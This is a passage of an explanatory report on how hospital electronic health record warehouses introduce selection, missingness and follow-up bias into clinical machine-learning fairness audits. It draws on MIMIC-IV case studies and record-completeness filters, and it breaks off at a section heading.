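# Electronic health record data warehouses as sources for clinical machine learning: selection, representativeness and follow-up bias

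## How routine care becomes research data, and what a fairness audit computes from it

An electronic health record (EHR) is a care provider's digital record of a patient's visits, diagnoses, tests, drugs and notes. Hospitals keep these records to treat patients and bill for the treatment. Many also copy them into a data warehouse, a research or reporting database that analysts can query without slowing the systems used on the wards. Much of clinical machine learning uses these copies to train and test models. *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records* (Gurupur, Hooshmand and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians have a certified EHR.

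An electronic health record warehouse contains the patients who came to a provider, the events that provider could record, and the race and sex that someone entered for each patient. It was not designed as a sample of any population. If its patients differ systematically from those a model will serve, the data have selection bias. Besides reducing accuracy, this can distort a fairness audit, which compares a model's errors or calibration across patient groups. When records are less complete for one group than another, the difference can look like a fault in the model or hide a real one.

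### One patient's path into the warehouse

Elena Marsh is an invented patient. She is 61, has had type 2 diabetes for five years, and has just moved to a city with two competing hospital systems, Northside and Lakeview. One night in March she goes to Northside's emergency department with a kidney infection.

At the registration desk, a clerk takes the patient's name, date of birth, sex and insurance. The form also asks for race and ethnicity, but she is in pain and the clerk moves on, leaving both fields blank. At a follow-up clinic in April, another clerk asks again, and she gives two races, Asian and White. Such late corrections are routine. In *Assessment of the integrity of real-time electronic health record data*, Liu, Pandya and colleagues (2026) compared successive copies of the records of Yale New Haven Health, a hospital system with about 2.4 million patients and 135 million encounters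 (recorded contacts such as visits or admissions). From one copy to the next, the race field changed for a median of 411 patients, ethnicity for 119, date of birth for 15 and sex for 6. Patients there report their own race. Liu and colleagues suspect that, among other causes, staff skipped questions in emergency visits and some people first declined to answer but later agreed.

Registration staff can also create a second record for a patient who already has one. Until staff merge the two records, the patient's history is split between them in the warehouse. At Yale, a median of 70 patient numbers a day disappeared when records were merged.

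The emergency physician treats the infection and mentions the diabetes only in the free text of the note. Northside has no earlier record of it, so when the clinic doctor enters the diagnosis in April, the disease appears to begin that month, five years late. *Strategies for Creating Robust Patient Groups to Study Diverse Conditions* (Ramey, Takasuka and Capra, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a patient reaches yet another health system and receives a diagnosis date ten years after the true one. Much else never enters the record. Staff measure weight and blood pressure at most visits, but clinicians document many conditions only when they suspect them, as Butzin-Dozier, Ji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Inference via Electronic Health Records in the National Clinical Cohort Collaborative*. Nobody at Northside has a reason to examine Marsh's heart, so her record has no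 entry showing that it is healthy.

After the visit, someone translates it into billing codes from the International Classification of Diseases. Most later studies will search these codes because they are far easier to search than notes. Two hospitals can code the same patient differently. Ramey and colleagues note that for a woman in early pregnancy with twins, one provider may choose O30.031, which specifies twins and the first trimester, while another chooses O30.90, an unspecified multiple gestation. A search for O30.031 would miss her at the second provider. Providers may also favour codes that insurers reimburse, or code only that day's complaint, so Marsh's March bill could easily list the infection and omit the diabetes.

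A program copies the day's changes out of the live system overnight. Hospitals that run software from Epic, a large US vendor, have a live database called Chronicles, a reporting copy called Clarity and a reworked copy called Caboodle. Most of them refresh Clarity daily, according to *Development and validation of the SickKids Enterprise-wide Data in Azure Repository (SEDAR)*, an account of a Canadian children's hospital's warehouse. A daily copy includes some records that are not yet final. At Yale, discharge times and statuses kept changing for four to seven days. Over three weeks of daily copies, such changes affected 814 patients with inpatient encounters and 7,624 with outpatient encounters, under half a percent of each group. These percentages understate the problem for recent visits, because the denominators include years of old encounters that were unlikely to change. A model trained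 on last year's final records therefore receives somewhat different data when it runs on last night's copy.

### Translation into a common data model

Raw hospital tables differ from site to site, so many warehouses translate them into a common data model, a fixed set of tables and codes that lets one query run in many places. The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP) model is among the most widely adopted. Each institution typically has to write and maintain its own translation, as *Bridging openEHR and OMOP* (2026) observes, so the translated data still reflect local decisions. *Preparing real-world data through common data model harmonization of cancer patient records* reports that, at the Modena Oncology Center in Italy, the gradual move from paper and repeated changes of software affected the completeness of the records in ways that the translation could not correct.

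Stanford Medicine admits a patient to its OMOP warehouse only if at least one qualifying event actually happened to that person, according to *A new paradigm for accelerating clinical data science at Stanford Medicine* (Datta, Posada and colleagues, 2020). A drug that a doctor ordered but nobody gave does not qualify. If Marsh went home before a nurse could start a drip, the warehouse would lose the order and the evidence that a doctor thought she needed one. The Stanford team also left out about 51 million notes without any text, which were probably failed attempts to start a note, and deleted some events dated before the patient's birth. These rules are reasonable but not universal. OHDSI, the open collaboration that maintains OMOP, asks in its version 5.4 specification for a row even for people without events, and tells sites to drop anyone without a year of birth. Two OMOP warehouses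 can therefore differ in whom they count as a patient before any researcher uses the data.

Race is handled worse than most fields. The OMOP person table has only one slot for it. OHDSI states that "Mixed races are not supported" and tells sites to enter 0 when they cannot establish a clear race. *Populating Race and Ethnicity*, a guide from HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health data, instead recommends entering "More than one race" in that slot and listing Asian and White as separate rows in another table. So Marsh can be classed as multiracial at one hospital and as unknown at another. The unknown group contains patients whose race, ethnicity or other group label is blank, declined or unusable.

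Under HL7's rules, "declined to answer", "unknown" and "not recorded" all become 0. The original wording stays in a side column, which OHDSI intends for reference and not for standard analysis. PCORnet, a US research network of health systems with its own common data model, keeps more of the distinctions: NI for a blank, UN for an explicit "unknown", and OT for a value that fits no category. HL7's listing of PCORnet's race codes also includes one for people who refuse to answer. Whether researchers can later tell patients who refused the question from those who were never asked therefore depends on which data model the hospital chose.

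### Removal of identifiers, and the table that remains

Stanford removes identifiers before it opens the data to its researchers generally. Its software searches the notes for names, places, dates and numbers, and replaces the names with invented ones so that any real name it misses is hard to distinguish from them. It shifts the dates it finds and treats ages above 89 as identifying. The software flagged about 1.4 billion of the 33 billion words in the notes, or about 4%, as identifiers. It is designed to remove too much rather than too little, so some clinical words are lost. Date shifting loses less information if all of a patient's dates move by the same number of days, because this preserves the intervals between events and obscures only the calendar dates. If each date were shifted separately, even the order of events could change.

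Stanford also bars anyone from linking the anonymous patient numbers back to medical record numbers, and this rule matters more for the study of missing outcomes. Nobody who works on that table can look Marsh up in an insurer's file or a death register, so any such link has to be made before the identifiers are removed. PCORnet, by contrast, keeps exact dates in its tables but leaves the tables at each hospital, where researchers send their queries and usually get totals back. Some of those dates are still approximate, because when a source gives only the month of an event, the site enters the first of that month.

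The data that reach researchers have large gaps. In Stanford's 2020 warehouse, all 2.7 million patients had at least one encounter and 95% had a recorded procedure, but only 67% had a diagnosis code and 46% had a recorded drug. The third of patients without a diagnosis code were not necessarily healthy.

Deaths are a good test because everyone agrees on what a death is and deaths matter to nearly every model. *A study linking patient EHR data to external death data* (2022) counts them in another Stanford database, which has about 4.56 million patient records. About 200,000 patients were marked as dead, only about 53,000 of them from the hospitals' own records and about 156,000 from a federal death file that Stanford had linked to those records. Without the file, roughly three-quarters of the patients Stanford now lists as dead would have appeared to be alive in the data.

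### How far different databases reach

In October Marsh wakes up unable to breathe. An ambulance takes her to Lakeview, where doctors admit her with heart failure. Whether a researcher sees that admission depends largely on the kind of database the researcher uses.

A single-hospital warehouse has the most clinical detail but captures the least care given elsewhere. *Compliant Self Service Access to Secondary Use Clinical Data at Stanford Medicine* (2024) explains that Stanford's warehouse covers an adult hospital and a children's hospital with separate Epic systems, linked by an index of patient identities. *Comparison of deep learning and conventional methods for disease onset prediction* (2024) reports that it had grown to around four million patients, including those from the hospitals' clinics and a further hospital. Even a warehouse that large doesn't record an admission to an outside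 hospital across town, so a warehouse of this kind at Northside has no records for Marsh in October.

Some regional networks combine the records of several health systems and link them to insurance claims, which record the care an insurer was billed for, whichever provider gave it. If Marsh's insurer takes part, the Lakeview admission appears as a claim. The insurer also records when her coverage began and ended, so a researcher can tell a year in which she received no care from a year in which her care would not appear in the data. However, claims contain little of the detail found in notes, and people without insurance have no claims. Researchers can also use the linked data to measure EHR continuity, the share of a patient's care that one EHR system captures.

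Databases that pool records from many providers cover even more patients. One example is the National Clinical Cohort Collaborative (N3C), which began as a national collection of COVID-19 records. Adding hospitals does not necessarily lengthen each patient's history, since care at a hospital outside the pool is still missing. Butzin-Dozier and colleagues add two complications. First, N3C included people with a COVID-19 diagnosis and matched controls, so selection depended on the disease. Second, its members submit data in different formats, including OMOP and PCORnet, and one format may capture a given condition more readily than another. An apparent difference between hospitals can therefore result from their data formats.

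### From records to a labelled dataset

Suppose a modeller at Northside wants to predict which adults with type 2 diabetes will be admitted to hospital with heart failure within a year. The warehouse has no ready-made dataset for this, so the modeller has to make a handful of decisions to construct a cohort, the set of patients selected for one study or model.

The first step is to apply inclusion rules, such as age 18 or over and a diabetes code. Marsh qualifies through her April visit, but a stricter rule requiring two codes on different days would have excluded her. Ramey and colleagues report that requiring two or more relevant codes sharply raised the share of correctly identified patients in a study of childhood leukaemia. That is a reason to use the stricter rule, although it is also more likely to include people who visit often.

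The index date is the moment at which the model would have made its prediction. For Marsh, it is the April visit. The look-back window is the period before that date from which the model may draw its inputs. Here it is twelve months, and Northside has data for about one of them. The outcome window is the period after the index date, also twelve months. Neither the inputs nor the inclusion rules may use anything that happens after the index date. Butzin-Dozier and colleagues warn that a database can come with its own index date. In N3C, the default is the day of the COVID-19 diagnosis or test, which is the wrong starting point for a study of anything that came before the infection.

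Finally, a short query labels each patient 1 if it finds a heart failure admission in the patient's outcome window and 0 ("no event") if it does not. A patient admitted for heart failure at Lakeview gets the same 0 as a patient who was never admitted for it, because the query finds no admission in either case.

OMOP guards against this with the observation period, which OHDSI defines as a span of time in which the tables contain the events that happened to a person, and in which the absence of a record means that the event did not happen. Outside that span, a missing record does not show whether the event happened. Insurers can take observation periods from their enrolment files. Most EHR systems have nothing similar, so sites infer the span, often from the first recorded event to the last, or to the last day of the database. Blacketer (2024) calls such inference challenging and inconsistent.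 Marsh, for example, returns to Northside for a blood test thirteen months after the index date. Her inferred observation period therefore runs without a break from March through the whole outcome window, and October counts as a month in which nothing happened to her.

A patient is lost to follow-up when they disappear from the data before the end of the period in which the outcome could occur. The outcome is then censored, meaning we know only that it had not happened by the last observation. Clinical trial staff telephone people who miss a visit, but a hospital rarely learns that a patient has moved away. Butzin-Dozier and colleagues consider it often impossible to tell a patient who has left from one who didn't need a doctor. The errors can be large. Ramey and colleagues cite a study in which as many as 33% of patients who used more than one medical centre were assigned the wrong type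 2 diabetes status.

Keeping only people with enough visits for an outcome to show favors sicker people, because they leave more records. Perets, Stagno and colleagues (2024) discuss this link between illness and the presence of data as informative presence in *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*. Butzin-Dozier and colleagues tried the restriction on simulated data and found that it distorted the estimated effect of a treatment. Estimating what would have happened had every patient been under observation came much closer to the true effect. They then compared the two approaches on real records, in a study of antidepressants and Long COVID. Both pointed to a protective effect, with little sign that uneven monitoring had biased the results. The size of the bias evidently varies, and an analyst usually can't know it in advance.

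### Why a value is missing

A person can be missing from a study like this in three ways. They may never have entered the database, because they use another hospital or none. They may have entered it but left, or had the outcome elsewhere, before the outcome window closed. Or they may be in the database throughout but have no usable group label. How much harm each of these does depends on why it happened. Statisticians classify the reasons using Donald Rubin's scheme, which Gurupur and colleagues write in symbols. M is 1 if a value is missing and 0 if it is present, X is all the recorded data, and Y is the unrecorded values.

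Values are missing completely at random when P(M | X, Y) = P(M), so the chance that a value is missing is unrelated to the patient. For example, if a laboratory freezer fails one weekend and spoils the samples that happen to be inside, fewer samples remain, but they are still representative.

Values are missing at random when P(M | X, Y) = P(M | X). The name is misleading, because the chance of a gap can differ between patients, as long as it depends only on recorded information. For example, a clinic might test the kidneys of every diabetic patient over 60 and a randomly chosen half of the younger ones. An average over all tested patients would over-represent the older patients. Because age is recorded, an analyst can correct this by counting each tested younger patient twice, which is the basic idea of weighting.

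In the remaining case, missing not at random, P(M | X, Y) ≠ P(M | X), so whether a value is missing depends on the value itself even after the analyst has accounted for everything on record. Marsh's admission is missing not at random if heart failure leads to people being taken by ambulance to Lakeview, since the outcome then goes unrecorded at Northside because it occurred. Group labels can also be missing not at random. If members of one ethnic group distrust the question about ethnicity and decline to answer it more often than others do, then whether a patient's ethnicity is recorded depends partly on what it is.

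The data alone can't show which case applies, because telling the last two apart requires the missing values. Gurupur and colleagues suggest combining expert judgement with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest distance between an observed distribution and an expected one. The test can show that gaps follow a pattern, but determining whether the pattern depends on the missing values requires someone who knows the clinic, or a second source such as claims.

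### What the audit computes

The finished model gives each patient a predicted risk, and the hospital picks a threshold above which it flags the patient for extra care. An auditor then sorts patients by group, by flag and by outcome. These counts are invented:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 500 |
| Outcome, flagged (true positives, TP) | 70 | 60 |
| Outcome, not flagged (false negatives, FN) | 30 | 40 |
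| No outcome, flagged (false positives, FP) | 90 | 40 |
| No outcome, not flagged (true negatives, TN) | 810 | 360 |
| Average predicted risk | 10% | 15% |

The usual measures follow by division:

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 70/100 = 70% | 60/100 = 60% |
| False negative rate | FN / (TP + FN) | 30/100 = 30% | 40/100 = 40% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 90/900 = 10% | 40/400 = 10% |
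| Positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 70/160 = 44% | 60/100 = 60% |
| Observed outcome rate | (TP + FN) / all patients | 100/1,000 = 10% | 100/500 = 20% |
| Average calibration gap | predicted risk − observed rate | 0 points | −5 points |

Is the model unfair to group B? It misses four in ten of B's cases against three in ten of A's, which looks bad for B. False alarms are equally common among the healthy in both groups. A flag is right more often in B, which an auditor who looked at nothing else might read as an advantage. Most of that advantage comes from the outcome rate. If p is the share of a group that has the outcome, then

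positive predictive value = (true positive rate × p) / (true positive rate × p + false positive rate × (1 − p)),

and p is twice as high in B. Anything that makes outcomes vanish from the records of one group will therefore push this measure down for that group, even if the model has not changed.

A model is calibrated when its predicted risks match the rates at which outcomes occur. In *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Alkan, Sivangi and colleagues (2025) give the example that, of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 15%, about 15 should have the outcome. Calibration by group requires P(Y = 1 | R = r, G = g) = r for every risk level r and group g, where Y is now the outcome, R the predicted risk and G the group. The last row of the table checks only the average. The model predicted 75 outcomes in group B and 100 occurred, so it understates B's risk by a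 quarter. A full check plots observed rates against predicted risks across the whole range. Alkan and colleagues give 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without as the recommended minimum for a precise check, and neither group here has 200 patients with the outcome.

The main finding, a ten-point difference in true positive rates, could also be due to chance. With 100 cases in each group, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 23 points.

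Many studies also report the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). It requires no threshold, but it does not detect the calibration error in group B, because raising every predicted risk in B by five points would not change the ranking within B.

All of these figures depend on the auditor having observed each patient, along with that patient's outcome and group. If the model had flagged Marsh in April, it would have been right, but the Northside audit would count her as a false positive because she was admitted at Lakeview. If the model had not flagged her, the audit would count her as a true negative. If her race came through the translation as 0, she would be in neither column. And if she had gone to Lakeview in March, no audit at Northside could include her. The cases that follow cover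 a missing patient, a missing outcome and a missing group in turn.

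## MIMIC-IV: fairness audits on the records of one Boston hospital

Hospitals seldom open their warehouses to outsiders. MIMIC-IV, the fourth version of the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, is an exception that researchers anywhere can use after completing training and signing an agreement. Many published fairness audits therefore describe the patients of one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

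### Who enters the database

Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) built version 3.1 of *MIMIC-IV* by listing every patient who entered the hospital's emergency department or an intensive care unit (ICU) between 2008 and 2022, then copying those patients' rows from the hospital's tables. People who only attended clinics are therefore not in the database. Of the 364,627 people listed, about 141,000 came only to the emergency department, 223,452 stayed in the hospital at least once, and 65,366 spent time in an ICU.

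Each step from the emergency department to the ICU changes the mix of patients. *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring* (2025) reports hospital admission rates in MIMIC of 53.6% for White patients, 39.5% for Black patients, 39.4% for Asian patients and 36.3% for Hispanic patients. Based on its fitted model, doctors appear to have sent Asian patients to the ICU only at a higher risk of death (about 6.4%) than White patients (4.7%) or Black patients (3.9%). An audit of ICU patients may therefore compare groups that doctors selected at different levels of illness.

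Deaths outside the hospital are easier to find than other outside events. Johnson and colleagues matched patients to state death records by name, date of birth and social security number, which raised the number of known deaths among ICU patients from 8,223 to 23,844. To protect identities, they removed any death more than a year after the patient's last discharge, and they take a blank date of death to mean that the patient survived that year. But the state records come from Massachusetts, according to MIT's *patients table* documentation, so a patient who went home to New Hampshire and died there would probably be counted as a survivor. If Marsh had been a patient here and had died at a rival Boston hospital in October, a researcher could find the date of her death but no record of her admission there.

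MIMIC-IV records race in a single field, which staff fill in at each admission, and MIT warns that the entry may change from one stay to the next. Patients or their relatives usually supply it. *Potential source of bias in AI models* (Pradhan, Haug and colleagues, 2025) explains that staff record it themselves when patients and relatives can't. Brown University's *Dataset Demographics* lists 33 labels for the 223,452 hospitalised patients. The label is "unknown" for 9,552 patients and "unable to obtain" for 2,468, and another 998 declined to answer, which together make up 5.8% of the total. A further 9,391 are labelled "other", and only 220 have the label for multiple races.

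Many patients of unknown race may well have been too ill to answer questions. In MIMIC-III, the predecessor of MIMIC-IV, *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) found that 20.3% of the 2,186 ICU patients of unknown race died in hospital, compared with 14.0% of the 573 whose race was known but fitted no category. An audit that merges the two groups hides this difference.

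### A readmission model that passes every test

Audits of MIMIC-IV have disagreed almost from the start. Meng, Trinh and colleagues (2021), in *MIMIC-IF*, called the mortality models they studied "generally fair". The team's published version, *Interpretability and fairness evaluation of deep learning models on MIMIC-IV dataset* (2022), reported unfairness. Models tended to have a lower AUROC in groups with higher mortality, and they relied on race to different degrees in different groups. Two audits from 2026 help explain how such findings can differ.

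Adisa (2026), in *An Integrated Framework for Explainable, Fair, and Observable Hospital Readmission Prediction*, predicted unplanned readmission within 30 days of discharge. The cohort had 415,231 adult admissions from an earlier release covering 2008 to 2019, and 18% led to a readmission. The models used 26 inputs, including age, diagnoses, medications and admissions in the previous year, but no laboratory results. Adisa audited one of them, which had an AUROC of 0.689, on 62,285 held-out admissions. It passed if the AUROC differed by no more than 0.05 between groups and the false negative rate by no more than 10 points. All 16 subgroups by race, age, sex and insurance passed. These are the results by race:

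| Group | Admissions | AUROC | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 41,364 | 0.689 | 38.6% |
| Black | 11,299 | 0.694 | 38.7% |
| Hispanic | 3,537 | 0.684 | 39.5% |
| Asian | 1,966 | 0.683 | 37.2% |
| Other or unknown | 4,119 | 0.690 | 40.5% |

The AUROC gap is 0.011, and Adisa reports a false negative gap of 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points. Both gaps are small, but the limits are generous enough that the hypothetical model in the previous section, which missed 40% of cases in one group and 30% in the other, would also have passed the false negative test.

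The group with the highest false negative rate combines patients labelled "other" with those labelled "unknown". Suppose that 58% of its readmitted patients are of unknown race, roughly the share of unknowns in the two labels combined across the whole database. If the model missed 46% of readmissions among unknown patients and 33% among those labelled "other", the average would still be about 40.5%. The true gap would then be 13 points, and the model would fail. There is no evidence that the rates are this far apart, but the merged figure can't rule it out.

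The audit's estimates are also imprecise. If 18% of each group were readmitted, the Asian group had about 350 readmissions and the mixed group about 740. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between them then runs from about −3 to 9 points, even before allowing for patients who appear more than once. The audit is reasonable evidence against a very large racial gap among these labels, but weaker evidence that the groups are equal.

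Adisa also describes the split between training and test data as chronological. But Johnson and colleagues shifted each patient's dates by a different random amount, into the years 2100 to 2200, so two patients admitted in "2130" may really have been admitted years apart. Researchers can recover only an approximate three-year period for each patient. Adisa does not explain how the split accounted for this. If it followed the shifted dates, the test set contains a mixture of years, and the similar readmission rates in training and test data are little evidence of whether the model would perform as well in later years.

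The outcome has a gap as well, since MIMIC-IV records a return to Beth Israel but not a readmission elsewhere.

### A mortality model whose verdict depends on the measure

In *Beyond Demographic Balance*, Al Noman, Hashem and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 17,883 ICU stays to predict which patients would die. They tested it on 4,400 stays, of which 494 ended in death, and compared it with several versions meant to be fairer.

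One attempt, reweighting, gave some training examples more influence than others. The reweighted model missed most of the deaths. Its median true positive rates were about 15% to 45% across ethnic groups, compared with roughly 70% to 96% for the original model and the other methods. Its false positive rate fell close to zero in every group, and its accuracy and AUROC stayed high, but high accuracy means little here because a model that flagged nobody would be right for 89% of the stays.

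For its own method, the team froze most of the network and retrained the last layers on equal numbers of patients from each combination of ethnicity, sex and insurance. This lowered false positive rates, for example from about 31% to 23% among Medicare patients, while true positive rates stayed around 80% or higher. To say which model is better, a hospital would first have to decide how many false alarms it will accept to predict one more death. The researchers also note that a model generally cannot have both equal error rates and good calibration in every group when death rates differ between groups.

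Whether a model seems to favour a group can also depend on which errors the auditor counts. Al Noman and colleagues used five ethnic categories, with no separate one for unknown race. Their "Other" category has 666 of the 4,400 test stays (15%), far above the share of hospitalised patients labelled "Other", so it almost certainly includes many patients of unknown race. In this category 17% died, compared with 10% of White patients. The retrained model caught at least 109 of the 116 deaths (94%), compared with about 75% of deaths among White patients, but it also gave false alarms for 28% of the "Other" survivors and only 21% of the White ones. An auditor would therefore conclude that the model favours the "Other" group if they looked at missed deaths, but White patients if they looked at false alarms.

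Dividing the groups further shows more variation, but the estimates are also noisier. The model correctly predicted 80.5% of deaths among Black patients overall, but 17 of 18 among Black women on Medicare and 2 of 5 among Black women in the "other" insurance category. With only five deaths, the 95% interval for that last group runs from about 12% to 77%. Larger subgroups give better evidence of variation. Among White patients, four combinations of sex and insurance with 41 to 101 deaths each had true positive rates from 68% to 78%.

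Both papers acknowledge that their data come from a single health system. Their results describe how particular models' errors varied across recorded labels among patients treated at Beth Israel. Adisa nevertheless suggests that US hospitals facing penalties for readmissions could use the framework, but the audit doesn't test this. Pradhan and colleagues are more optimistic about MIMIC in general, because its data resemble those of eICU, a database from 208 US hospitals. That similarity is encouraging for some clinical questions, but it doesn't show that a model's error gaps would be the same elsewhere. The two audits also don't independently confirm each other, because they use data from the same hospital.

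### When the order matters more than the result

If patients too sick to answer are more likely to have no recorded race, a missing entry helps to predict death, which is an example of informative presence. Sisk, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Informative presence and observation in routine health data*, distinguish this from informative observation, in which the timing or frequency of measurements carries the information. They show two ICU patients from MIMIC, one with many more blood glucose readings than the other. That patient's glucose was higher and much more variable, which is probably why staff checked it more often.

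*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) was an early large-scale study of how laboratory test orders predict survival. It covered 272 common tests and the records of 669,452 patients from two large Boston hospitals. For each test, it compared how well the result predicted three-year survival with how well the hour, weekday and frequency of the orders did. Sisk and colleagues summarise the finding as showing that the timing of a test could predict mortality better than its result. A blood test at three in the morning usually means that somebody was worried, and the doctor may have been responding to signs that were never recorded.

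Pradhan and colleagues examined whether this process differs between groups by looking at lactate, which doctors measure in the blood to judge the severity of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. They selected 15,601 adults with sepsis from MIMIC-IV, excluding people of unknown or "other" race. The results below adjust for severity of illness and other differences. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

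| Comparison | Odds of a lactate test on day 1 | Rate of testing during the ICU stay |
|---|---|---|
| Black vs White | 1.19 (1.06–1.34) | 1.01 (0.94–1.09) |
| Asian vs White | 1.08 (0.93–1.24) | 1.08 (0.95–1.23) |
| Hispanic vs White | 0.98 (0.89–1.08) | 1.12 (0.99–1.26) |
| Women vs men | 1.02 (0.96–1.09) | 0.94 (0.90–0.98) |

Black patients were somewhat more likely to have the test on the first day. Among patients with a first-day test, women then had about 6% fewer tests than men. Limited English made no clear difference to either outcome. These effects are small, and the researchers doubt that they matter clinically.

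How patients were admitted mattered much more. Patients with a planned admission had lactate tests 70% more often, and those with private insurance 7% more often. The paper's discussion section reverses the direction of both effects. Since 20% of White patients but only 11% of non-White patients had planned admissions, a model that uses the number of lactate tests could pick up a racial difference even if doctors test similar patients equally. The study is fairly reassuring about bias in doctors' testing decisions, but only for one test and for patients whose race is known.

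### How filling the gaps can reverse a fairness result

Most models need a value for every input, so analysts fill the blanks with estimates, which is called imputation. The simplest method uses the average of the measured values. Some analysts use each group's average instead, hoping to treat a minority more accurately. Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, proved that this can have the opposite effect.

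For a fixed filled-in value, the average squared error is

(filled value − true average of the missing values)² + variance of the missing values.

Suppose that measured lactate averages 4 in group B and 3 among all patients. If values in B are missing randomly, they also average 4. Filling them in with the group average then adds no error to the first term, and using the overall average adds 1. If doctors instead skipped the test for patients in B who looked well, the missing values might average 2. The group average would then add 4 and the overall average 1. The measured data are identical in both cases, so an analyst can't tell from them which method is better for group B.

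Jeanselme and colleagues simulated three ways in which such gaps might arise: poor access to care, guidelines designed around other patients, and doctors who test only when they expect an abnormal result. Each simulation had 100,000 people in the majority and 1,000 in the minority. When the minority had poor access to care, switching between the overall average and the group average changed the minority's AUROC by more than 0.1. The overall AUROC barely changed, because the minority was only 1% of the population. No method produced the smallest gap in all three scenarios.

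They then used real data, the first-day laboratory tests of 36,296 ICU patients in MIMIC-III, to predict death within the following seven days. Filling missing values with the overall average gave an AUROC of 0.745, and filling them with separate averages for Black and non-Black patients gave 0.744. The choice barely changed the AUROC, but it reversed a gap between the two groups. If the hospital gave priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk, the model would miss a smaller share of deaths among Black patients than among the rest when it used the overall average, and a larger share when it used separate averages.

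The test set had only about 3,600 patients, so some of this reversal may be due to chance. Still, the reversal is a good reason to repeat an audit with several imputation methods, as Jeanselme and colleagues recommend. Neither of the 2026 audits reports doing so. Adisa replaced missing values with medians and added markers to show which values were missing, and other choices might have produced different gaps between groups.

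### Using missingness as a signal

Sisk and colleagues argue that people who build prediction models should often welcome informative presence. A researcher who wants to know what causes a disease has to remove the distortion, but a model that only needs to predict can use it. In 24 of the 36 methodological papers they reviewed, the proposed solution was to give the model a marker for whether a test was done, or a summary such as the number of tests. A simple version is

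log-odds of the outcome = β₀ + β₁X + β₂Z + γR,

where X is the test result (filled in if missing), Z is something always on record, such as age, and R is 1 if the test was done and 0 if it was not. The coefficient γ captures what the decision to test adds to the prediction.

In the MIMIC-III experiment, Jeanselme and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.736 when they filled in missing results using the patient's other results. Adding markers for missing tests raised it to 0.785, a much larger improvement than any choice between averages produced. But when they used group membership to fill in the missing results, the markers also widened the AUROC gaps by sex and by insurance. In the simulations, markers helped when doctors tested only patients they were worried about, and harmed the minority when its members had less access to tests. In the second case, a missing test gave no information about a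 person's health, but the model could not detect this.

The signal also depends on local testing habits. If doctors at one hospital order lactate only when they suspect serious illness, a model might learn to double the odds of death whenever the test is present. At a second hospital that measures lactate in everyone on arrival, the model would then predict an 18% risk for a patient whose risk should be 10%. New guidelines could cause the same error at the first hospital.

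Using the model can also change the signal. Once staff need a lactate value to obtain a prediction, they will order the test for more patients, and the presence of a result will be less informative. Sisk and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which a high predicted risk leads staff to monitor a patient more closely, and the extra monitoring then raises the predicted risk further. They recommend regular checks after a model goes into use. A held-out test set from Beth Israel can't replace those checks, because its patients were tested under the same local habits as the training patients, before the model could influence anyone's decisions.

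## Filtering for "complete" records: 19 filters on four databases

Instead of filling gaps in the data, many researchers restrict their cohort to patients whose records look complete. Patients use more than one hospital, so a single hospital's records may lack the event being studied. Harvard Medical School's *Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records (EHRs)*, the website of a project on this practice, gives two typical rules: at least one visit a year, or age, sex and race all on record.

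*Digital Health Data Quality Issues*, a systematic review, distinguishes four meanings of "complete": a record contains some observations about the patient, every type of data the study needs, values recorded often enough, or enough information to predict an outcome. The review found that papers rarely examine these separately.

### How the common filters work

Most filters are short queries. A demographic filter excludes patients whose age, sex, race or address is missing. A data filter requires at least one diagnosis, drug or clinic visit. A repeat-visit filter requires a minimum number of encounters within a fixed time, and an observation-period filter requires a minimum time between the first record and the last.

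None of these filters checks whether the patient also received care elsewhere. Elena Marsh passes a one-year observation filter at Northside even though her admission to Lakeview is missing. A healthy neighbour fails the same filter, despite having a complete record, because she came to Northside only once that year, with a sprained wrist, and needed no other care.

The filters measure contact with the hospital, and sick people have more of it. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia, using the scale on which anaesthetists grade a patient's general health. Patients in class 4, who have life-threatening disease, had laboratory results on about five times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1, and drug orders on almost seven times as many. A rule that requires several laboratory results will therefore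 keep a far larger share of class 4 than of class 1.

*Biases introduced by filtering electronic health records for patients with "complete data"* (Weber, Adams and colleagues, 2017), an early multi-site study of this problem, applied all 65,536 combinations of 16 filters to the records of 12 million patients at seven health care systems. Only 35.0% of all patients had a diagnosis on record, but 90.9% of those with at least one medication did. If a team required a medication first and then a diagnosis, the diagnosis filter would remove only 9% of the remaining patients. It would look harmless only because the medication filter had already removed most of the people without a diagnosis.

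Weber and colleagues then ran the filters on a separate claims database of 7 million members, which included care from any provider. Most filters selected people who were older and more likely to be female. The filters could also exclude large parts of the population whose data were complete.

Stricter visit rules also change how common a disease appears to be. *The effect of number of healthcare visits on study sample selection* (Rasmussen-Torvik, Furmanchuk and colleagues) varied the minimum number of visits in 2016 at three health systems in the American Midwest. Raising the minimum from two to six nearly halved the number of patients. The share with a heart attack code rose by 57% at one site and 36% at another. If half of all patients remained at the first site, about 79% of its heart attack patients would have remained (0.5 × 1.57). Limiting the comparison to patients aged 46 to 65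 did not bring the sites closer together, so no standard correction could undo the effect. A model trained on the six-visit patients would learn the higher rate and overstate the risk for people who visit twice a year.

### Who leaves when the filters run

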